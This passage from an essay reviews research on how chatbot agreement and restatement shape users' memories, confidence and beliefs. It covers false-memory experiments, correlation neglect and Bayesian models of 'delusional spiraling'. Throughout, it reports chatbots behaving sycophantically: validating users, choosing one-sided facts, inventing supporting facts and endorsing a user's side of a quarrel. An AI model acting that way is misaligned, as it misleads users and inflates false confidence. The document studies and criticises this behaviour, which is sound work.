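Participants hardly remembered individual websites of either kind, with probabilities of 0.01 for the AI sites and 0.05 for the human ones, so this does not show that people forget AI sources in particular. Metzger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may never have paid attention to the sources, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot about their own manager knows that they are asking a chatbot. Still, the result makes it plausible that the worker would later remember the generalisation about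 managers as a plain fact and forget that it came from a chatbot. They would then have no reason to check it more carefully than anything else they know.

### Does a conversational partner keep the boundary clearer?

Some research on cognitive self-esteem, or how highly people rate their own ability to think and remember, suggests that talking to a machine makes people less likely to take its knowledge for their own. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025) compared the self-ratings of 164 people with and without access to search tools. People rated themselves higher when they had access, and those who started with lower ratings changed more. This may be because people count what they can look up as part of what they know.

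Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025), in *Mind or Machine?*, examined whether this also happens when people get information from a digital agent. In their first experiment, using a search engine raised cognitive self-esteem, but using an agent did not. The second suggested that a humanised agent may even lower it, compared with a less human agent or with thinking alone. The researchers conclude that a conversational agent seems to help people distinguish what they know from what they looked up.

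The team had presented findings from both experiments by 2019, before publishing them, according to the University of Illinois College of Media's *Doctoral student Hamilton researches relationships with technology*. Students who had used a "program" on a digital assistant thought themselves smarter than students who had used an assistant named "Sasha" did. Assistants at that time answered questions but did not develop a user's half-formed thought over several paragraphs.

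Rating one's own memory is also different from saying who had a particular idea. People might rate themselves lower after using Sasha because they had just compared themselves with a capable partner. Even if a named agent does make the boundary clearer, this protects against internalising errors, where users claim the agent's knowledge as their own. It could do nothing for externalising errors, where users credit the agent with their own ideas, or could make them worse, since a partner with a name and a personality is easy to credit.

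### False memories after talking to a chatbot

Other experiments test whether chatbots can change what people remember about an event. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. A chatbot that used a language model produced more false memories than a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script or no interview. Participants still remembered some of the false details a week later.

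The conversation itself may add to the effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot led to significantly more false recollection. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and that the article had no particular personal relevance for participants.

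False information from an AI can also distort memory without any conversation. In *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*, 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, the next day, an AI-generated report about it. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* that errors in such reports can distort how people remember and perceive an incident.

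Participants in these experiments confused two outside sources, such as the video and the chatbot. The false details came from the researchers' questions, the chatbot or the report. None of the experiments tested what happens when the user supplies a mistaken idea and the chatbot repeats it back. The experiments are better evidence about the handover, which the chatbot introduced but the worker might later remember the manager mentioning.

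*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its participants began with their own recollections. The researchers showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery and, 15 minutes later, had them write a witness statement with GPT. Some used the default GPT and others a guided version with instructions based on a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour after writing, everyone answered questions about the video.

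Among users of the default version, those who felt they had understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust GPT's output. With the guided version, people's sense of clarity matched their actual recall better. Users of the default version also judged the intruder more harshly. The sample was very small, and no group wrote without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved or worsened memory.

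Some people using the default version gave GPT what they remembered and had it build on that, while others asked it for details they might have missed. A chatbot whose only information about the robbery is the witness's account can supply such details only by guessing from what usually happens in robberies. If the witness includes a guess in the statement, nothing there will distinguish it from what they saw.

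## Why a restated belief can pass for a second opinion

The worker with the cancelled meetings could avoid the memory errors described so far by rereading the transcript. Rereading would not protect them from dependence neglect, because a transcript does not show how strongly the chatbot's agreement supports their belief.

### What agreement is worth

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio. If a chatbot agreed with true suspicions twice as often as with false ones, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 2. To update a belief, a person converts it to odds and multiplies:

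new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the worker starts out 20% sure that the manager plans to dismiss them, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Three replies agree, and the worker treats each as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds double three times, from 0.25 to 2, and the worker is now 67% sure.

But suppose the chatbot agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. If the second and third replies merely reword the first, they add no further evidence.

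| How the worker counts the replies | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate replies, ratio 2 each | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Three separate replies, ratio 1.125 each | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| One reply and two rewordings, ratio 1.125 | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The worker overrated each reply and counted one reply three times. Correcting either mistake would remove most of the increase in confidence. The worker would be 33% sure after correcting only the count, and 26% sure after correcting only the ratio.

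The same chatbot disagrees with 10% of true suspicions and 20% of false ones, so its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of one half. A single disagreeing reply should lower the worker's confidence in the suspicion from 20% to 11%, a much bigger change than an agreeing reply justifies.

Even 22% may be too high. A chatbot might agree more often with true suspicions because people who hold them have better evidence to describe, but the worker already used that evidence to arrive at 20%. Given the same account, the chatbot would be equally likely to agree whatever the manager intended, so its agreement has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate at 20%. The exception is a reply that points out an implication of the evidence that the worker had missed.

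### Repetition and familiarity

People rarely do this arithmetic and instead go partly by how familiar a claim feels. They tend to rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues describe a study that showed people trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks. Repetition made both true and false statements seem truer, although the effect faded after five to ten repetitions. A chatbot usually produces paraphrases, which can work about as well as exact repetition.

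Familiarity can also make an opinion seem more widely held. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students learned about a focus group of New Jersey homeowners discussing whether the state should preserve open space. Students who read one supportive comment from one homeowner estimated, on average, that 57% of all New Jersey homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 66% among students who read three supportive comments from the same homeowner, and 72% among those who read three from different homeowners.

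One person repeating an opinion had about 60% of the effect of two more people expressing it (9 points compared with 15). Weaver and colleagues put the figure at 90% on average across their studies, but they seem to be comparing the raw estimates rather than the increases. By that measure, the figure for a single comment in the New Jersey study would already be 79%.

Repetition can make an opinion seem more widely shared even when people know that it all comes from one person. In another experiment, 305 people read an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party, and some saw two extra copies of it on the page, as if the software had duplicated it. The copies raised estimated support within the party from 38% to 44%. The result held among the 271 people who correctly reported that there was one writer and that the messages were identical.

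Knowing a group's real opinion protected people from being misled by repetition only briefly. Princeton students knew that their fellow students opposed adding professional schools. When they read three statements from one student in favor of such schools, those who estimated student support immediately were unaffected by the repetition. Those who first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article estimated more support after three statements than after one (4.4 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The worker might likewise dismiss an agreeable reply while reading it and be swayed by it the next morning.

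These experiments measured how common an opinion seemed, not whether readers came to share it. Weaver and colleagues also cite a 1981 study in which three arguments from one student were no more persuasive than one argument. The worker could also make a suspicion familiar without a chatbot, by lying awake thinking about it. To explain why a chatbot's reply might count for more than brooding, something must make the reply look like another person's view.

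### Several reports from one source

In the worker's case, everything the second party knows about the manager came from the worker. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied a similar arrangement using invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group of 80 people read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. A second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

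The researchers repeated the experiment with several changes. The table shows how many points more confident people were than those who had read one article on each side.

| Version of the experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News about Japan, after naming the sources | 14 | 11 |
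| News about Japan, only people who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News about a bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first four versions, there was no statistically significant difference between four sources and one source cited four times. People could pick out the experts' names afterwards, so they had mostly noticed the repetition. The student essays all contained the same six facts, so extra information can't explain that result. The result in the fourth row is less clear, because the comparison involved only 79 people and the six-point gap could reflect some discounting.

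People did discount repetition when the claim was about the bear. Four articles quoting the same student who had seen it were hardly more convincing than one article, perhaps because repeating a sighting obviously does not add a witness. The worker's exchange includes both a claim about an observable event and a claim that depends on inference. Nobody would think that the chatbot had confirmed the cancellation of the meetings. But the worker can only infer the manager's intention, just as people can only infer the future of an economy, so the chatbot's view of that intention may seem to add something.

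The finding is uncertain. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from a 2023 collection of student projects, and records it as a failure. Connor Desai and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed. In one recent study they cite, participants gave slightly more weight to independent experts overall, but only 23% did so consistently.

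Their own experiments suggest that the number of repetitions matters. People read up to ten social media posts in which experts supported genetically modified crops, with either a different expert in each post or the same one throughout. Confidence rose in both groups over the first few posts. After that, it kept rising when the experts were different but levelled off when the expert was the same. A second experiment, with experts opposing the crops, produced a similar pattern. The analysis covered 132 people in the first experiment and 146 in the second, after the researchers removed those who misremembered the number of experts.

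If chatbots work the same way, the first few agreeing replies would cause most of the unwarranted rise in a user's confidence, and the twentieth would add little. But the posts repeated the same point, while a chatbot can give a new reason each time, so the user's confidence might keep rising for longer.

It is also partly reasonable to trust a source that many people cite. If four journalists all choose the same expert, that expert may be unusually good, and participants in earlier studies often gave this as their reason. This reasoning does not apply to the worker, because the worker's account of the manager was the only one the chatbot had.

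### Double counting when the rule is known

A news reader has to guess how the articles depend on each other. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) told participants exactly how their information was produced, so they didn't have to guess. The participants, mostly students, were paid for accurately estimating the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75.

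One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the first computer's 12, followed by reports from three go-betweens, each of which had averaged the 12 with one of the remaining estimates. Their screen showed 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The best answer was still 7.75, because they could work backwards to the original numbers. But anyone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, which gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of the correct 25%.

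The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person over ten such rounds, from 0 (no double counting) to 1 (taking the reports entirely at face value). In the basic version, the median score was 0.05 with independent numbers and 0.68 with the averaged ones. Participants had to calculate some go-between reports correctly before they could start, so they knew the rule and could do the sums.

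Most people in the second group either corrected almost fully or hardly at all. Tripling the pay made them spend longer on the problems but did not reduce the bias. The bias vanished with only two computers and one go-between, although in that version the go-between's report was the right answer. When the researchers added two more go-betweens without making the mathematics harder, people double counted again. Switching between independent and averaged numbers from round to round reduced the bias, and so did a hint to think carefully about what the go-betweens do.

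In the worker's conversation, the worker plays the role of computer A, and each reply is like a go-between's report that mixes the worker's suspicion with whatever the model adds. The worker's task is harder than the participants' was, because nobody knows how much of each reply comes from the worker and how much from the model. More replies also make the overlap harder to see. But the common source in these experiments was always a stranger or a machine. People might recognize their own opinion coming back to them more easily than a number from computer A, or they might find it especially convincing because they already agree with it.

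### Accepting a stronger version

A restatement also rarely matches the original exactly. The worker reported two cancelled meetings, and the chatbot called them a pattern. Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own stated choice has been switched, can help show whether people notice such changes.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and, after they answered, used a magic trick to reverse the wording of two statements. When participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one of the changes. Participants often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

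These people believed the altered answers were their own, whereas a chatbot's sentences are clearly not the user's. The closer parallel is a reply that begins "so what you're describing is" and then describes something slightly worse than what the worker said. A worker who accepts that summary may start finding reasons for the stronger claim, and the chatbot's agreement with it will seem to them like agreement with what they thought all along.

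### Why a diary does not feel like a witness

The worker could have written the suspicion in a diary and reread it every evening. Rereading would have made it familiar, but few people would cite their own diary to a friend as a second opinion. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), by the University of Exeter philosopher Osler, offers an explanation for why a chatbot is different. The paper starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they think with. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. A chatbot can be a tool of this kind because it is always at hand, stores what the user has told it and helps to develop those ideas.

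Other people can confirm what we perceive, which a notebook can't do. In Osler's example, someone who hears a ringing noise asks their partner whether they hear it too, to find out whether the noise is in the room or is tinnitus. We also check our interpretations this way, such as what we think a quarrel with a colleague meant. A conversational chatbot seems to offer the same kind of confirmation because it answers as a person would. Osler calls it a "quasi-Other" and stresses that users need not believe it is conscious to feel that someone has agreed with them.

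A human partner can observe the user's situation directly, but a chatbot can't. When Osler told the chatbot Claude that their mother was hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, the reply accepted the story and suggested talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer. The reply felt like outside confirmation, but it was based on the user's own description of the situation.

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail believed he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars* and had discussed the plan with a chatbot companion called Sarai, which praised his training. Osler suggests that in earlier years Chail might have planned the attack in a journal. A journal would have stored the plan but could not have answered when he asked whether he was still loved. Osler also thinks the saved messages may have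 served Chail as written proof that someone else endorsed his beliefs.

Chail had psychosis, and one case can't show that the conversation made his beliefs firmer than writing in a journal would have. Osler's paper is a philosophical argument that describes how agreement feels but doesn't measure how much weight people give it. An experiment could test the argument by showing people the same restatement of their own idea, labelled either as an automatic summary of their notes or as a reply from a chatbot with a name. If Osler is right, the reply labelled as a chatbot's should raise their confidence more.

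In experiments on memory by Hamilton and colleagues, a humanised agent seemed to help people keep its knowledge apart from their own. If so, humanising an agent could also make its agreement seem more independent, because users who clearly see the agent as separate from themselves have more reason to feel that there are two opinions.

Human friends also mislead each other, and couples can talk themselves into a shared false memory. Interviewed for Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler replies that other people at least have their own connection to the world, whereas the user is always at the centre of a conversation with a chatbot. Osler also sees no easy remedy, because a chatbot can check the capital of France but cannot check whether a user who feels nervous about tomorrow's presentation really has one.

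### Telling an echo from evidence

People know that flatterers agree with everyone, but they may still not discount a chatbot's agreement enough. Discounting it means moving the likelihood ratio towards 1, and to do that users need to know how often the chatbot agrees with false claims. Their own conversations are a poor guide, because they mostly tell it things they believe and so will think it is right when it agrees. Even users who know the general rule may not apply it, like the people who said that separate sources were more believable and then gave one source almost as much credit as separate ones.

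Restating an idea can also expose its weakness. If the chatbot had written, "You think your manager plans to dismiss you because two meetings were cancelled," the worker might have noticed how little evidence there was. But this works only if the restatement keeps the gap between evidence and conclusion visible, and words like "pattern" and "handover" hide it.

The best reason to take a chatbot's reply seriously is that it may contain real knowledge. Suppose it correctly says that managers in most companies ask for project summaries before annual budgets. This changes how much the worker can infer from their manager's request for a summary, even though it reveals nothing new about that manager. The worker should check the fact and count it once, without treating the chatbot's agreement or disagreement as further evidence.

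The definition of the likelihood ratio suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether the chatbot would have replied differently if the claim were false. The worker can test this by starting a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, giving the same facts, and saying that the manager is probably just busy. If the chatbot agrees with that too, its agreement in the first conversation only repeated the worker's own belief. If it gives the same assessment both times, the assessment does not depend on which theory the worker presents, but it could still be wrong because both conversations rely on the facts the worker chose to include.

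Information about this particular manager has to come from someone or something other than the worker. A colleague who mentions having to write the same summary is a better source than the chatbot, even if the colleague has no opinion about the manager's plans.

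## What agreement from a chatbot does to confidence

The worker received three agreeable replies. A long conversation can contain hundreds, and each one can affect what the user says next. In February 2026, two groups of researchers published mathematical models of this feedback. Both groups assumed that users reason perfectly from the evidence as they understand it, and asked whether an agreeable chatbot could still make such users sure of something false.

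### Twelve agreeing replies

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
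2. The chatbot privately receives some facts that bear on the question, such as the result of a study on autism and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

In step 3, an impartial reply truthfully reports a randomly chosen fact. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic.

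In the simulations, vaccines are safe and the user starts out undecided. The chatbot receives two facts per round, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes 99% sure within 100 rounds that vaccines are unsafe. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

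With these numbers, a fact that suggests danger has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5). A naive user, who thinks every reply is impartial, multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time the chatbot supports the claim. Starting from even odds, this user is 98.9% sure after eleven supporting replies in a row and passes 99% with the twelfth, which brings the odds to about 130 to 1. The worker, who started at 20%, would need fifteen to pass 99%.

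The naive user's mistake is to ignore that the reply depends on what they said. A sycophantic reply supports the user's claim whether or not it is true, so the correct multiplier for an agreeing reply is:

(π + (1 − π) × 0.6) ÷ (π + (1 − π) × 0.4)

| Sycophancy rate π | Correct multiplier | Justified confidence after twelve agreeing replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 83% |
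| 0.8 | 1.05 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

The naive user ends up at 99% in every row. They remember the conversation perfectly and make no arithmetic errors, so the model shows the effect of dependence neglect without any failure of memory.

In the simulations, naive users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. Spirals were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of just 0.1, and at a rate of 1 they happened in half of all conversations. When the rate is 1, every reply is made up to please the user, so the direction their beliefs take depends on the opinion they happen to state first.

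Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user has said. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, so false information alone does not explain the sycophantic chatbot's effect.

### When the chatbot may only state facts

To test whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would solve the problem, Chandra and colleagues simulated a fact-bound sycophant, which reports only true facts but picks the one that best supports the user. Naive users spiralled less often with it than with one that could invent facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1.

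In the model, if the user states the false claim, both of the chatbot's facts count against it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot has at least one true fact that supports the claim, and reports it. An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew how the chatbot chose its replies but had to infer its sycophancy rate during the conversation. These informed users spiralled much less often. With the inventing chatbot, they still spiralled significantly more than the baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher rates, spiralling became less common because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. The fact-bound chatbot's sycophancy was harder to detect, and its effect on informed users kept growing with the sycophancy rate. It misled them more often than the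 inventing chatbot did.

The paper's title makes the result for informed users sound worse than it is. Someone who reasons correctly from a correct model of the chatbot will be wrong at most 1% of the time when they are 99% sure. An informed user who starts undecided can therefore spiral in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the sycophancy rates they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but point out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

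The naive user is in much greater danger, so the actual risk depends on how naive users are and how sycophantic chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues put the sycophancy rate of leading models at 50 to 70%, based on a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions. But only 14.7% of cases in that study involved a model abandoning a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot discussing a user's manager picks the response that most flatters the user.

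### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

The second model, from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), describes a milder kind of sycophancy. The user tells the chatbot their hypothesis, and the chatbot produces an example of what you would expect to see if it were true. The user treats the example as a fair sample of the world and adjusts their belief accordingly.

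Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief does not change at all. Suppose that users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it. The chatbot draws its examples from those hypotheses, so each example *d* turns up exactly as often as the users expected, with probability P(*d*). The average new belief in a hypothesis *h* is then:

sum over all *d* of P(*d*) × [p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) ÷ P(*d*)] = p(*h*)

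The part in square brackets is the belief of a user who has seen *d*. The two P(*d*) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible examples under *h* add up to 1, which leaves p(*h*), the belief the users started with.

Imagine 100 people who are each 50% sure of a false claim. Half of them state the claim to the chatbot and half state its opposite. With the same odds as before, the chatbot's example supports the claim for 30 of the 50 who stated it and 20 of the 50 who denied it. Fifty people therefore become 60% sure of the claim and fifty become 40% sure, so their average confidence is still 50%. A chatbot that took its examples from the real world would have given 40 people a supporting example and 60 an opposing one, and the average would have fallen to 48%.

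Over many rounds, the group splits into people nearly certain of the claim and people nearly certain of its opposite, a change the average does not show. All of them have become more confident, but as a group they know no more than when they started.

The result depends on users stating each hypothesis in proportion to their belief in it. Real people may well state their favourite every time, which makes the problem worse. If someone is 60% sure of a claim and always states it, their confidence would rise to about 61.5% on average after one round, whether or not the claim is true.

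In both models, the chatbot is the user's only source of information, so neither shows what happens when the user can also ask other people.

### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their current guess and rated how likely it was to be right. The chatbot then gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

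The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot could confirm this guess by offering 8, 10, 12 or challenge it by offering 2, 8, 14. Some participants got a chatbot instructed to confirm their guess, some got one instructed to challenge it, some got random even numbers, and some got GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

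| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To challenge the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default model were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random examples, yet their confidence rose. The random group's low confidence was mostly appropriate, since 70% of them had not found the rule.

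A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, but none about how to choose sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share with the default model. Batista and Griffiths do not report a statistical test of that difference, but it gives no sign that praise was what kept people from finding the rule.

The evidence that confirming examples prevent discovery is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the confirming and challenging chatbots (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison between the default model and random examples. The effects on confidence were much larger and clearer.

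More people also dropped out of the random group. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of that group but only 1.8% of the confirming group, perhaps because random examples were frustrating. This can't explain the main result, because even if everyone who left the random group had kept their original confidence, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

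The stakes were low, since participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and had no reason to care whether the rule was "even numbers". The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that some ways of choosing examples are worse than others, but not that people would have done better alone.

The chatbot's sequences all fit the true rule, so they did more than repeat the participants' guesses. The participants erred by treating examples chosen to suit their guesses as a fair sample, a form of dependence neglect. But they may not have known how the chatbot chose its examples, in which case they lacked the information to correct for the selection.

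### Political attitudes and personal quarrels

None of the experiments on agreement and confidence asked participants who had introduced each idea, so their results can be evidence of dependence neglect or ordinary persuasion, but not of externalising or internalising errors.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people hold short conversations with chatbots, most of them about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the participant's view and others to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Chatbots that validated people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that questioned those views had the opposite effect.

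The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only agreed or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). One-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

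Most of the effect on attitudes was therefore persuasion, since people heard new facts that favoured their side. This is still a problem if they did not realise that the chatbot had picked the facts to suit them, and many apparently did not. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. Someone who believes a chatbot is impartial has no reason to discount its agreement, like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

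Discussing a quarrel with a chatbot is closer to the worker's situation, because the chatbot hears only one side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those whose chatbot disapproved, a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

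The effects were larger in two experiments in which another 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read a single reply. An endorsing reply raised participants' ratings of how much they were in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. But the dilemmas weren't the participants' own, so these experiments are weaker evidence of what happens when a chatbot repeats a user's own belief back to them.

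Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, having found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. Without that group, the gap could come partly, or even mostly, from people who lowered their opinion of themselves after criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. It also notes that researchers use "sycophancy" for different things, from accepting a factual error to failing to question how a user describes a situation, so results for one kind may not hold for another.

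In one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers trusted the supposed person more, but the label made no difference to how much the endorsement changed their judgement. In the other experiment, a warm and human-like style made no difference to judgement either. These results count against the idea that a chatbot's agreement seems more independent when the chatbot appears more human. The experiments do not test Osler's comparison between a chatbot and a diary, because even the plainest reply came from a second party.

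The most direct sign of dependence neglect in this research is that participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots were only echoing what the participants had said. The more objective people thought a chatbot was, the more its endorsement affected them. But this is a correlation, and people may have found a chatbot that agreed with them more objective because they were already convinced they were right.

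### When sycophantic advice brings people closer together

The strongest evidence against the gloomy predictions comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30, such as deciding how to invest some money, deciding how much to share with a stranger, or predicting what a company would earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their final choice either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot.

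The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's existing leaning. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that these participants would move further apart.

Participants also became more confident that they had made the best choice. This confidence had some justification, unlike the false certainty in the number puzzle, because the chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Participants did not become significantly more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured.

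A second version of the chatbot had instructions to make people feel confident about their leaning, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. With this version, people no longer converged, but they did not move further apart than people who had no chatbot. Agreement therefore pulls people towards their original view, but in these tasks the useful information in the replies offset that pull.

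Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to be sycophantic and adjust for it, which would make them more like the informed user than the naive one. In support, they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. This evidence is indirect, because they did not ask participants how slanted they expected the advice to be. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that people see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

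The chatbot in this experiment was fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's standard chatbot. Sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024. They note that Rathje and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes only from chatbots with special instructions, not from standard models. The corresponding result from Cheng and colleagues' live conversations is less reassuring, because their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading products did.

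The opening message in these tasks usually described the whole decision, so the chatbot knew about as much as the participant and could point out something they had missed. With the worker's problem, it can only guess at the manager's intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identity is at stake. Three-minute conversations also can't show what happens over weeks.

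### When the chatbot argues back

Chatbots can weaken people's beliefs as well as strengthen them, and they are unusually good at weakening belief in conspiracy theories. A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with an AI that argued against a person's favourite conspiracy theory substantially reduced their belief in it. The same team has now repeated the experiment and tried to find out why it works.

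In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand report two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Average belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the first and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 in a control group that talked to the AI about something else. In the second experiment, 23% of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

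The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI reduced belief about as much when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons produced an estimated 79% of the original effect. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the AI still said that the theory was false.

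A chatbot's disagreement alone therefore had little effect. If its agreement alone has equally little effect, a chatbot that repeats a user's idea back should do less harm than one might fear, and the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues also suggests this. But agreement may have more effect than disagreement, because people tend to demand less evidence for something they already believe.

The control group provides a small test of whether people become more confident in an idea when an AI restates it. The AI summarised each participant's theory in a statement, which participants rated before and after a conversation about something else. Reading the statement a second time did not make them more confident. However, the AI had only summarised the theory, not agreed with it, and participants had already read the statement once before their first rating, so the ratings could not show any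 effect of that first reading.

The effect also appears with recent conspiracy theories, not just old ones that the model has learned a lot about. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. After people discussed the theory with the model, their belief was about 7 points lower than after an irrelevant conversation, and about 6 points lower than after reading a fixed list of information. Facts seem to reduce belief more when they address the person's own reasons.

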